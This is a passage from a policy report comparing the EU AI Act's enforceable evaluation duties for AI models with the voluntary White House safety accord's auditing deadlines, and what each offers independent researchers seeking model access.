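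The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, enough to change the decision of all three companies in the earlier example. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, appoint experts to evaluate it, and demand access to the source code. These powers do not cover access for researchers working on their own projects.

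### The White House deadlines

The American equivalent is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until the White House published dates on December 3.

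By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and wait years for a report.

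In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the question is still a good one, because a company that can choose any auditor may choose a lenient one. OpenAI has already said that its embedded assessments fulfill its commitments under the accord, so some companies may meet the deadline with arrangements they already had.

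| Commitment | Date | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| EU: outside evaluation before release | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Evaluators the company appoints |
| EU: free access after release | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Evaluators who meet the company's criteria, possibly including university researchers |
| Accord: external auditor | December 31, 2026 | The auditor |
| Accord: minimum control standards | January 31, 2027 | Nobody outside the company |

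The accord could help independent researchers indirectly if companies publish their standards or the auditors' findings, because researchers could then compare a company's stated controls with how its public model behaves. But the deadlines do not entitle any researcher to use an unreleased model, see a chain of thought or keep an account open.

### Mandated and voluntary access compared

Voluntary access has so far gone deeper than required access. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic goes well beyond anything the EU code guarantees. Lawmakers find it hard to require more because their rules have to suit every company and still make sense when the technology changes, but a company and an evaluator who trust each other can agree on an unusual arrangement in a few weeks.

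Companies also tend to cooperate better when they want the evaluation to succeed. Their engineers can explain a confusing result or suggest a test the evaluator had not considered. A company that takes part only to avoid a fine may send only the required files, answer questions narrowly, and argue over how much it must provide.

The EU's experience with social media shows how long such arguments can last. The Digital Services Act became law in 2022, but researchers could not apply for platforms' nonpublic data under it until October 2025. The Commission began investigating the platform X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A doctoral student who needed the data in 2023 might have graduated before the decision. Still, the law let the Commission punish a company that did not want to cooperate and would have given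 researchers nothing under a voluntary program.

A legal duty also lasts longer, though governments can weaken it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, before they had taken effect. But changing a European law takes months of public negotiation, whereas the UK institute lost its early access after a request from one White House office. The accord is closer to the voluntary arrangements in this respect, because a company can withdraw and a later administration can lose interest.

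The choice matters most to researchers who need access for years. A university group that studies how released models respond to pressure could rely on the EU's guarantees for a long project, if a company admits it. A group that studies activations still depends on a company's goodwill, and should plan its work so it can finish on an open-weight model if access ends.
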